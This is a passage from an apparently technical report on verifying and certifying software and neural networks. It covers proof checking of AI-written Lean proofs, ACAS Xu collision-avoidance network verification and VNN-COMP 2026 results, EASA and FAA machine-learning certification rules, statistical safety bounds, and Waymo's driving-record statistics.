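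The next step is to check the axioms. Lean and Rocq can both list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The list should contain only the standard ones, with no placeholder for a missing step. A Lean tool called comparator automates much of this. A person writes down the intended statement, and the tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Somebody also has to run the check on a computer they control, preferably in a sealed-off environment, since AI-written code may do something unexpected. This can require a powerful computer. The mathematician who writes the Xena blog had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to check Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem.

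A proof, like a Common Criteria certificate, applies to a specific version of the software. Where Claude had to repair a library before it could finish a proof, the theorem covers the repaired code, and anyone still running the old release has the bug. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for libraries that needed no changes. Cryspen reruns its proofs whenever somebody changes the code.

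The last check is whether the assumptions hold where the program will run. For the 123 libraries, this depends on whether the program uses several threads, which processor it runs on, how it loads the library and whether it can receive more than 64 MB at once. A web server on an x86 machine would violate several of these assumptions. The proofs would still be strong evidence about the source code, but the operator should keep testing the server.

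## Proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A trained neural network is also a program, and in some ways a simple one that multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and repeats this over several layers. The usual obstacle to proving it correct is the lack of a specification. The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, are an exception because engineers trained them to copy a table that already contained the right answers. Researchers have tested verification methods on them for almost ten years.

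### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS, the collision-warning system on today's airliners, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. The designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the odds of what happens next. A computer calculated the best action for every situation and stored the results in a table. Even after engineers reduced the table about 180-fold, it was more than 2 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 512 MB of memory in a recent flight management computer.

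Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks and needs less than 3 MB. The system has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured anticlockwise from the drone's heading, in radians |
| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the drone's, in radians |
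| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the drone and the intruder, in feet per second |
| τ | Seconds until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height |
| a_prev | The previous advisory |

There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

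Each network has 300 units in six layers between its input and output. A unit calculates z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties to prove. Property 3 covers an intruder that is close, straight ahead and approaching. The network must not advise "clear of conflict":

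IF 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 AND −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 AND ψ ≥ 3.10 AND v_own ≥ 980 AND v_int ≥ 960, THEN the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

Property 8 covers an intruder behind the drone and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction. The previous advisory was "weak left" and τ is 100 seconds. The network should either repeat "weak left" or give the all-clear:

One property covers encounters in which the intruder is at a distance ρ of 0 to 60,760 feet, at an angle θ of −π to −0.75π radians from the ownship's heading, and on a heading ψ within 0.1 radians of the ownship's. Both aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int, are between 600 and 1,200 feet per second. Under these conditions, either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

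### Verifying a small network by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method propagates intervals through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method does not account for the fact that a and b depend on the same x, so they cannot both reach 1 at once. a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and b reaches 1 only when x is −1.

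Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

- If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Once every unit is fixed as either "passing" or "zero", the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers have to skip nearly all of them, which is possible because many units stay in one state throughout a small region of inputs.

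Better bounds also save splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, (x + 1)/2. Likewise, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, so the proof needs no case split. The best current verifiers propagate such linear bounds through the network on graphics processors and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

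### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a claimed violation quickly by running the network on it. To prove that it is also NP-hard, they showed that a verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as (p OR q OR NOT r).

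With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate that clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the ReLU's input is zero or less and its output is 0, so the clause equals 1. If none is true, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause equals 0. A network that adds up n such clauses reaches n only if all of them are true. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that determines whether the output can reach n therefore also solves the puzzle.

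Unless P equals NP, then, no verifier can be fast on every network. Individual networks can still be easy, as the two-unit example was.

### Reluplex in 2017

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

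| Property | Networks tested | Holds | Violated | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: intruder far away and much slower, so "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4: intruder close and straight ahead, no "clear of conflict" | 42 each | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the right advisory in one region each | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
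| 7: no strong turn when τ is 100 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to complete the 41 proofs of property 1. On eight easier problems with a four-hour limit, it solved all of them, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

The two kinds of violation had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the table. This confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The property did not allow for this and so was too strict, although its writers had a reference table to consult.

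### The 2026 competition

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools.

The ACAS Xu set now has 186 cases, because the organisers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Each case has a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved every case, including property 7, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. The first 45 cases in the published list appear to be property 1, and the French tool PyRAT proved each of them in under three seconds, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours.

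| Networks | Learned numbers in each | Cases | Time limit per case | Result of the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 139 proved, 47 violated |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 123 proved |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 8 minutes | 36 violated, none proved |

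A team led from the University of Illinois developed the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it with Claude Code in two months.

The VGG16 result contradicts the general claim in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) that formal methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. But each VGG16 proof covers only limited changes to one chosen photograph, affecting anything from a single pixel to all of them, and the same tool failed more often on the much smaller vision transformers. The size of the input region and the way a network was trained can matter more than its number of parameters. Levy and Perl's claim is better supported for harder questions, such as exactly what share of a region violates a property. Calculating this took hours even for ACAS Xu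 networks, whereas a statistical method came within one percentage point in under 16 minutes. But the statistical method assumes that the network's scores follow a normal distribution, at least after a standard adjustment.

The verifiers are part of the trusted base, and they make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. The organisers can expose a false "proved" only if another tool finds a violating input. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, far more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and a false proof here would be hard to catch because the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where an attack could find a violation. The organisers' longer-term goal is for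 tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean and Rocq do.

### What the proofs leave out

The ten properties cover only chosen regions of the input space. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of it, if the ranges in property 7 are taken as the whole space. At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so an intruder 1,800 feet away arrives in less than a second. A strong turn would change the drone's heading by less than three degrees in that time. The property is worth proving because a network that failed it would be badly broken, but it doesn't require a warning early enough to be useful.

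Rounding can also break a proof. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again, because there is no room for the last digit. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

Two processors that add up the same layer in a different order can get different scores because of rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore argues that verifiers should prove properties of the network as deployed, not of a version that uses exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard systematically searched for and found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims, as reported in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, but Katz and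 colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

Rounding matters most where two scores are almost equal. An engineer can address this by proving that the right advisory's score is better than every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error on the aircraft's computer. PyRAT already accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The most serious omission is that the properties don't cover how the advice changes over time. The system updates its advice about once a second, and each turn changes the next set of inputs. Suppose an intruder is dead ahead and a turn either way would avoid it. A network that alternates between "weak left" and "weak right" never outputs "clear of conflict", so it satisfies property 3 at every step. But each turn cancels the last, and the drone flies into the intruder. The previous advisory is an input partly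 to keep the advice consistent, but none of the ten properties rules out such a sequence.

### Proofs about the whole encounter

A closed-loop proof covers the network and the aircraft's motion together. One method starts with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds. It calculates every advisory the network could give from that set, then every position the two aircraft could reach by the next update, and repeats. If none of the sets contains a collision, no encounter that began in the first set can end in one. Each calculated set has to be slightly too large to be sure of including every possibility. The excess can grow from step to step until a set includes a collision that could not happen, and the method raises a false alarm.

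Christensen and colleagues report that Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer proved in 2019 closed-loop avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source relatives of the horizontal and vertical ACAS X systems. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so a proof about it doesn't cover a faster intruder. A later comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance found no tool that could both settle every question and handle large problems.

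VNN-COMP includes some closed-loop problems in which the network under test contains a model of the vehicle. In one set, the tools must prove that a safety condition, once true, stays true after every step, which is the same kind of invariant as the one for the train doors in the B method. Three tools solved all 12 cases, proving the condition in six and finding violations in the other six, but these systems have at most six state variables. Another set concerns the stability of a small drone. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 cases and found violations in the other 12. A second neural network approximates the drone's physics in these cases, so how well the proofs apply to a real drone depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

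### Safety nets

Another approach is to add a safety net for cases where the network may be wrong. Engineers compare the network with the reference table in advance and store the correct advisory wherever they can't show that the two agree. In flight, the system checks these stored advisories first and uses the network only if none applies.

French researchers proposed the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. They divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network over each whole box. That study covered only one value of τ and one pair of speeds. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead ran their networks at every grid point in the tables for HCAS and VCAS.

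| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point even if the network is inaccurate, but a less accurate network needs a longer list of exceptions. Christensen and colleagues found that networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units kept the list shortest, and that wider layers gave little further improvement. Both systems answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. The researchers also argue that the exhaustive check would meet several objectives that European regulators have drafted for machine learning in aircraft.

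The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for an ACAS X table, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than ACAS X does. A list of the correct advisory at each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the safety net meant to replace it. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter packing could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list, but the HCAS networks alone take more space than the 2 MiB HCAS list.

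Safety nets could still be useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, too many for a plain list on current hardware. Nobody has yet shown how many exceptions networks of that scope would need, and Christensen and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate for a production system.

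The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. HCAS distinguishes 41 directions around the drone, about nine degrees apart on average, and the safety net rounds every real measurement to the nearest grid point. The original system instead blends the scores of neighbouring points, so the two systems can give different advice when a measurement falls between points. "Correct" here means only that the advice matches the table, so the safety net reproduces any bad advice the table contains.

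### Networks without a reference table

Safety nets need a complete table of correct answers, and nobody has one for an image classifier. VGG16, one such classifier, takes 150,528 numbers as input. Even if each could only be 0 or 1, the number of possible images would have more than 45,000 digits. Engineers also have no exact rule for determining the correct answer for each image, so even a computer fast enough to go through them all could not fill in the table.

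Researchers mostly prove local robustness instead. They pick an image and a small distance, and prove that the network gives the same label to every image within that distance. The proof only compares the network's labels with each other, so they can all be wrong. If the network labels a photograph of a cyclist as a tree, a robustness proof shows that it labels all the nearby images as trees too. The proof also doesn't cover photographs of cyclists outside the chosen distance.

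Even this limited property is hard to achieve. According to Ladner and colleagues, a network trained specifically to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could also prove that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 parts in 255. With changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures for a similar network fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. The traffic-sign readers in the competition were not robust at all in most of the cases tested, although two of the three identified more than 95% of German test signs correctly.

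For some tasks, engineers can get closer to a real specification by adding a model of the camera. One set of VNN-COMP problems concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures of the taxiway. Researchers trained a second network to generate such pictures from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and joined the two networks. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so a tool can check the steering against the aircraft's actual position. Nine tools solved all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding one violation. But the proofs cover only pictures that the second network can generate, so they don't cover snow or glare on the taxiway if it never learned to generate them.

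## New aviation rules for certifying machine learning

A manufacturer that wants to put an image-reading network in an aircraft has to convince an aviation authority that the network is safe, even though there is no exact specification or table of right answers to check it against. DO-178C can't provide all the evidence, because it depends on tracing code to written requirements. EASA and the FAA have spent years working out what evidence to accept instead, and neither has finished.

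### Where DO-178C stops working

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a research system that finds and reads airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera. A reviewer could trace all the code that runs its networks, but the same code would run a network trained for a different task. The ability to read signs is in the learned parameters, which nobody can trace to requirements.

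Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

A study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which Zietsman (2026) quotes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, concluded that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Engineers can only measure how often a trained network's answers meet the requirement on the pictures they try, even though the network can give the same answer to the same picture every time.

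The requirements therefore become statistical as well. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate takeoff weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power. Because they couldn't specify the correct weight for every set of readings, they required the average error to be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight.

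The average error can be within the limit even when one error is dangerously large. A helicopter might weigh 5,000 kg empty and at most 10,000 kg at takeoff. If the estimate of its weight is wrong by 200 kg on 99 flights and by 5,000 kg on the hundredth, the average error is 248 kg, which is within the 300 kg allowed.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The manufacturer must give adequate grounds for confidence that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. It must also show that the network generalises, meaning it performs well on data it wasn't trained on, and that it remains stable under small disturbances.

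Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, engineers define, train and check the network on ordinary computers. In the second, they build it into the aircraft's computer and check it again.

The first step is to define the network's **operational design domain**, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Dmitriev and colleagues chose three American airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, none of them night. They also set three ranges each for the camera's height, sideways offset and distance from the sign. The domain ends at 16 metres, so a sign 20 metres away is outside it. Valot and colleagues require their system to detect when its readings leave the domain and to mark its output as invalid.

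**Data requirements.** Each of these conditions becomes a requirement for the training and test pictures. Because the pictures determine what the network does, Dmitriev and colleagues treat them as high-level software requirements. They tagged the pictures with the conditions shown, so a reviewer can trace from conditions to pictures and back, as with conventional code.

Covering every condition takes fewer pictures than covering every combination of conditions. The sign reader's domain lists 20 values, and four well-chosen pictures could include them all, but those values form 1,296 combinations. A collection with many pictures taken in fog and many taken at dusk may have none taken in fog at dusk in Boston.

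EASA wants evidence that the domain has no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the network's stability in each. That is feasible for 1,296 boxes, but the weight estimator takes 14 readings at each of 25 moments, or 350 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half would create 2^350 boxes, a number with 106 digits. Engineers can merge or rule out many of them but must justify doing so. Checking boxes also can't reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as a sign half covered by a tarpaulin.

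**Training and verification.** Engineers then train the network and test it on data not used in training. One of the sign-reading networks scored an average precision of 100% on its test pictures. Those pictures came from a flight simulator, so the score is weak evidence of how the network would perform with a real camera that has rain on its lens.

Valot and colleagues also require a test set large enough to give 99% confidence that the average error over the whole domain is within 5% of the measured average. If the standard deviation of the errors is about equal to their average, roughly 2,650 independent takeoffs are enough. Ruling out a rare large error would take many more.

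**Implementation and the second check.** The aircraft's processor and compiler usually differ from those used in training, which can change the rounding. Valot and colleagues therefore require the network on the aircraft to match the trained network's output bit for bit. If it does, the earlier test results also hold for the aircraft's computer. They also replaced a function that needs slow exponentials with one that limits values to between 0 and 1. The learned numbers are in a separate data file, so engineers can retrain the network without changing the certified code. The team tested the implementation on two existing avionics computers with different processors and compilers, with a limit of one millisecond per estimate.

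### Two networks that check each other

How strict the evidence must be depends on how the sign reader is used. Dmitriev and colleagues assign level D to a reader that only shows signs to a pilot who is also looking out of the window, since a failure there is minor. They assign level C to one that warns the crew or brakes automatically before the aircraft crosses a holding line, and level A or B to one that guides an aircraft that taxis by itself.

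To reach level C, Dmitriev and colleagues used two networks with different designs. Different people developed them in different programming languages, with pictures from different flight simulators. A monitor forwards the first network's answer only if the second network detects the same sign in roughly the same place. The researchers argue that each network then needs only level D evidence.

The monitor measures agreement by dividing the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area they cover. It accepts any result of at least 0.32. For example, two identical boxes offset sideways by half their width score 0.33 and pass. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than basing it on how large a position error would be dangerous.

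The argument also depends on the networks making different mistakes. Like the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, they might fail together, for example by both misreading the same faded sign. If the networks disagree, the monitor withholds the answer, which prevents a false reading but may leave an aircraft approaching a holding line without a warning.

EASA might not accept the lower level for each network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system. Having two independent networks is a better reason for a reduction, but the manufacturer would have to show that they are independent.

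### What each document allows

EASA classifies AI by the role of the person using it, separately from the assurance levels A to E. An AI Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention.

The documents also distinguish between kinds of learning. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, a program looks for patterns in data without such answers, and in reinforcement learning it learns by trial and error from rewards.

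| Document | Latest status | AI levels | Kinds of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | 1 and 2 | Mainly supervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules |
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed AI rules | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
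| ED-324/ARP6983, a joint industry standard | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Not based on AI levels | Supervised learning |

None of these is binding law yet. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still apply those objectives to a particular aircraft through special conditions and, according to its roadmap, already does so. EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under that roadmap.

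NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. A second proposal, which will apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that on 10 September EASA still had to respond to the comments on the first proposal and had not published the second.

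EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing ED-324/ARP6983 together so that European and American authorities can accept the same evidence, as they do with DO-178C. In August 2025, the target date was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December, and the working group next meets on 7 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

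The standard's first edition will cover only levels C and D, and only supervised learning. The weight estimator has a second learned component that detects unfamiliar data for safety, but the standard doesn't cover this component because it uses unsupervised learning.

### The FAA's approach

EASA began with general guidance, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual products. A company proposes a learned function, then agrees with the FAA in an "issue paper" on what evidence will show that the function meets the existing rules. The FAA changes its methods only where they clearly don't work.

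The first approvals are meant for "learned" AI, which no longer changes once it is in service, while "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in flight, is left for later. AIA, the American manufacturers' association, thinks current certification largely suits learned AI. AIA is right about the code that runs the network, but the coverage problem shows that it is too optimistic about the network itself.

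The best-documented case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, see this as proof that existing processes can handle new kinds of evidence.

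The FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would then have to show that the installed system meets those requirements. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about the rules for conventional software.

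### Why the work stops around level C

The Collins agreement is at level D and covers the method of approval. The sign reader is a research project. Valot and colleagues assumed level C for the weight estimator and didn't report an approval. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's status paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) describes AI assistance for aircrew as "already being explored". It mentions no approved product, but it isn't a register of approvals, so one may still exist.

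EASA has decided not to accept learned components at levels A and B for now, because aviation has little experience with them and no accepted way to assure them. The committee behind ED-324, which includes the authorities, couldn't agree on guidance for those levels.

Simple arithmetic supports their caution. Suppose the sign reader sees 30 signs per flight hour, and a dangerous misreading would be a major failure condition, which the rules allow once in 100,000 hours. The limit is then one dangerous misreading per 3 million signs. By the 3/T rule, engineers would have to test it on 9 million signs without a dangerous misreading to show this with 95% confidence. They would need 900 million signs for a hazardous condition and 90 billion for a catastrophic one. Thirty frames of the same sign count as one test, because they are not independent.

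Conventional software doesn't have to meet such figures either, but its developers can offer readable code, traceable requirements and sometimes proofs. The case for certifying a neural network relies much more on statistics.

### Generalisation bounds and the MLEAP project

EASA's guidance asks manufacturers for a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on how much worse a network may perform in service than in its measured results. One way to get a bound is to use fresh test data. With n independent pictures and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

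true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 100 / 2n)

For 10,000 pictures, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. This works only if the pictures are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet and nobody has used them to choose between networks.

A bound based on the training data is much harder to get, because training picked this network out of a vast number of possible ones precisely for doing well on those data. The simplest remedy is a bound that holds for all the possible networks at once. A network with a million 32-bit numbers has up to 2^32,000,000 versions, and the last term becomes

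√((ln 2^32,000,000 + ln 100) / 2n)

For 10,000 pictures, this bound is about 33, or 3,300%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 110 billion pictures. Mathematicians have found much tighter bounds for some networks, but for large ones a separate test usually gives a better answer.

EASA commissioned the two-year MLEAP project to find practical methods for this and for judging whether data are complete and representative. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that they identified and assessed "some methods and tools" on complex aviation examples and proposed a general development process based on the W. It doesn't claim they found a bound that suits every network or a general test of completeness. Nearly two years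 later, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* still called evidence of completeness "a significant engineering hurdle".

### A proposal to certify black boxes statistically

Levy and Perl propose assessing a network without examining its internals. An authority would first set a maximum failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand. The developer would then measure whether the network stays within the limit.

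The measurement has two steps. A program called RoMA takes one picture the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to those scores and calculates how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a safety margin.

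Their example is a car's emergency braking system. The authority allows one failure in a billion hours and divides this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but don't give it for this limit. With 99% confidence and no measured failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires

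n = ln 100 / (2 × (10^−9)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 pictures

At a million pictures a second, this would take about 73,000 years. A pass-or-fail test with no failures would need only ln 100 / 10^−9, or about 4.6 billion pictures. A computer could process those in 77 minutes at that rate, but somebody would first have to collect that many independent pictures of pedestrians.

These figures are based on a limit of one failure per billion pictures, but the authority set the limit per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one wrong answer could cause a failure, the pass-or-fail test would need about 500 trillion pictures.

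RoMA uses the normal distribution to estimate tiny probabilities from few copies of a picture. But a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, and a thousand copies rarely reach much beyond three, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are no measurements. The method also starts only from pictures that the network gets right, so it doesn't count a pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear picture.

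Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a small region where failures are catastrophic, and that full validation would need a real deployed system. Their proposal is more convincing for limits such as one failure in a thousand, where the pass-or-fail test needs only about 4,600 pictures. The proposal would also require an authority to state publicly what failure rate it accepts, and outsiders could repeat the test after every software update.

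### Road vehicles and industry

ISO published a counterpart for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It adds guidance on machine learning to two car-safety standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. Like learning assurance, ISO/PAS 8800 covers data, training and testing, and it adds monitoring after the car is on the road. It calls for a structured argument that the system is safe enough, but sets no general failure rate for a network. For industrial machinery, ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 22440 to connect AI with functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which divides AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which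 no adequate methods are known.

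## Waymo's driving record as statistical evidence of safety

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars that rely on neural networks to recognise their surroundings. By mid-2026 the cars had driven far enough for a direct comparison with human drivers, at least for crashes that injure people. Aviation, by contrast, has too few learned components in service for anyone to judge them by their record.

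### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Its baseline was the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

The calculation is the 3/T bound used earlier for airliners, counted in miles instead of hours. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human one, the cars must cover this distance without a death:

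3 / (1.09 × 10^−8 per mile) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are slightly safer than human drivers takes many more miles, because the two death rates are close. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would give an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% lower injury rate.

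*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is sound for large improvements. If the cars were 80% safer than people, RAND's simpler formula would give a requirement of only 78 million miles, which can't be right because even a perfect record needs 275 million. But the expected number of deaths over 5 billion miles is 43, which is enough for the approximation to work, so the 5 billion figure is still valid.

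Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by then. They suggested pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo has since collected most of its miles in public service.

### The record to June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

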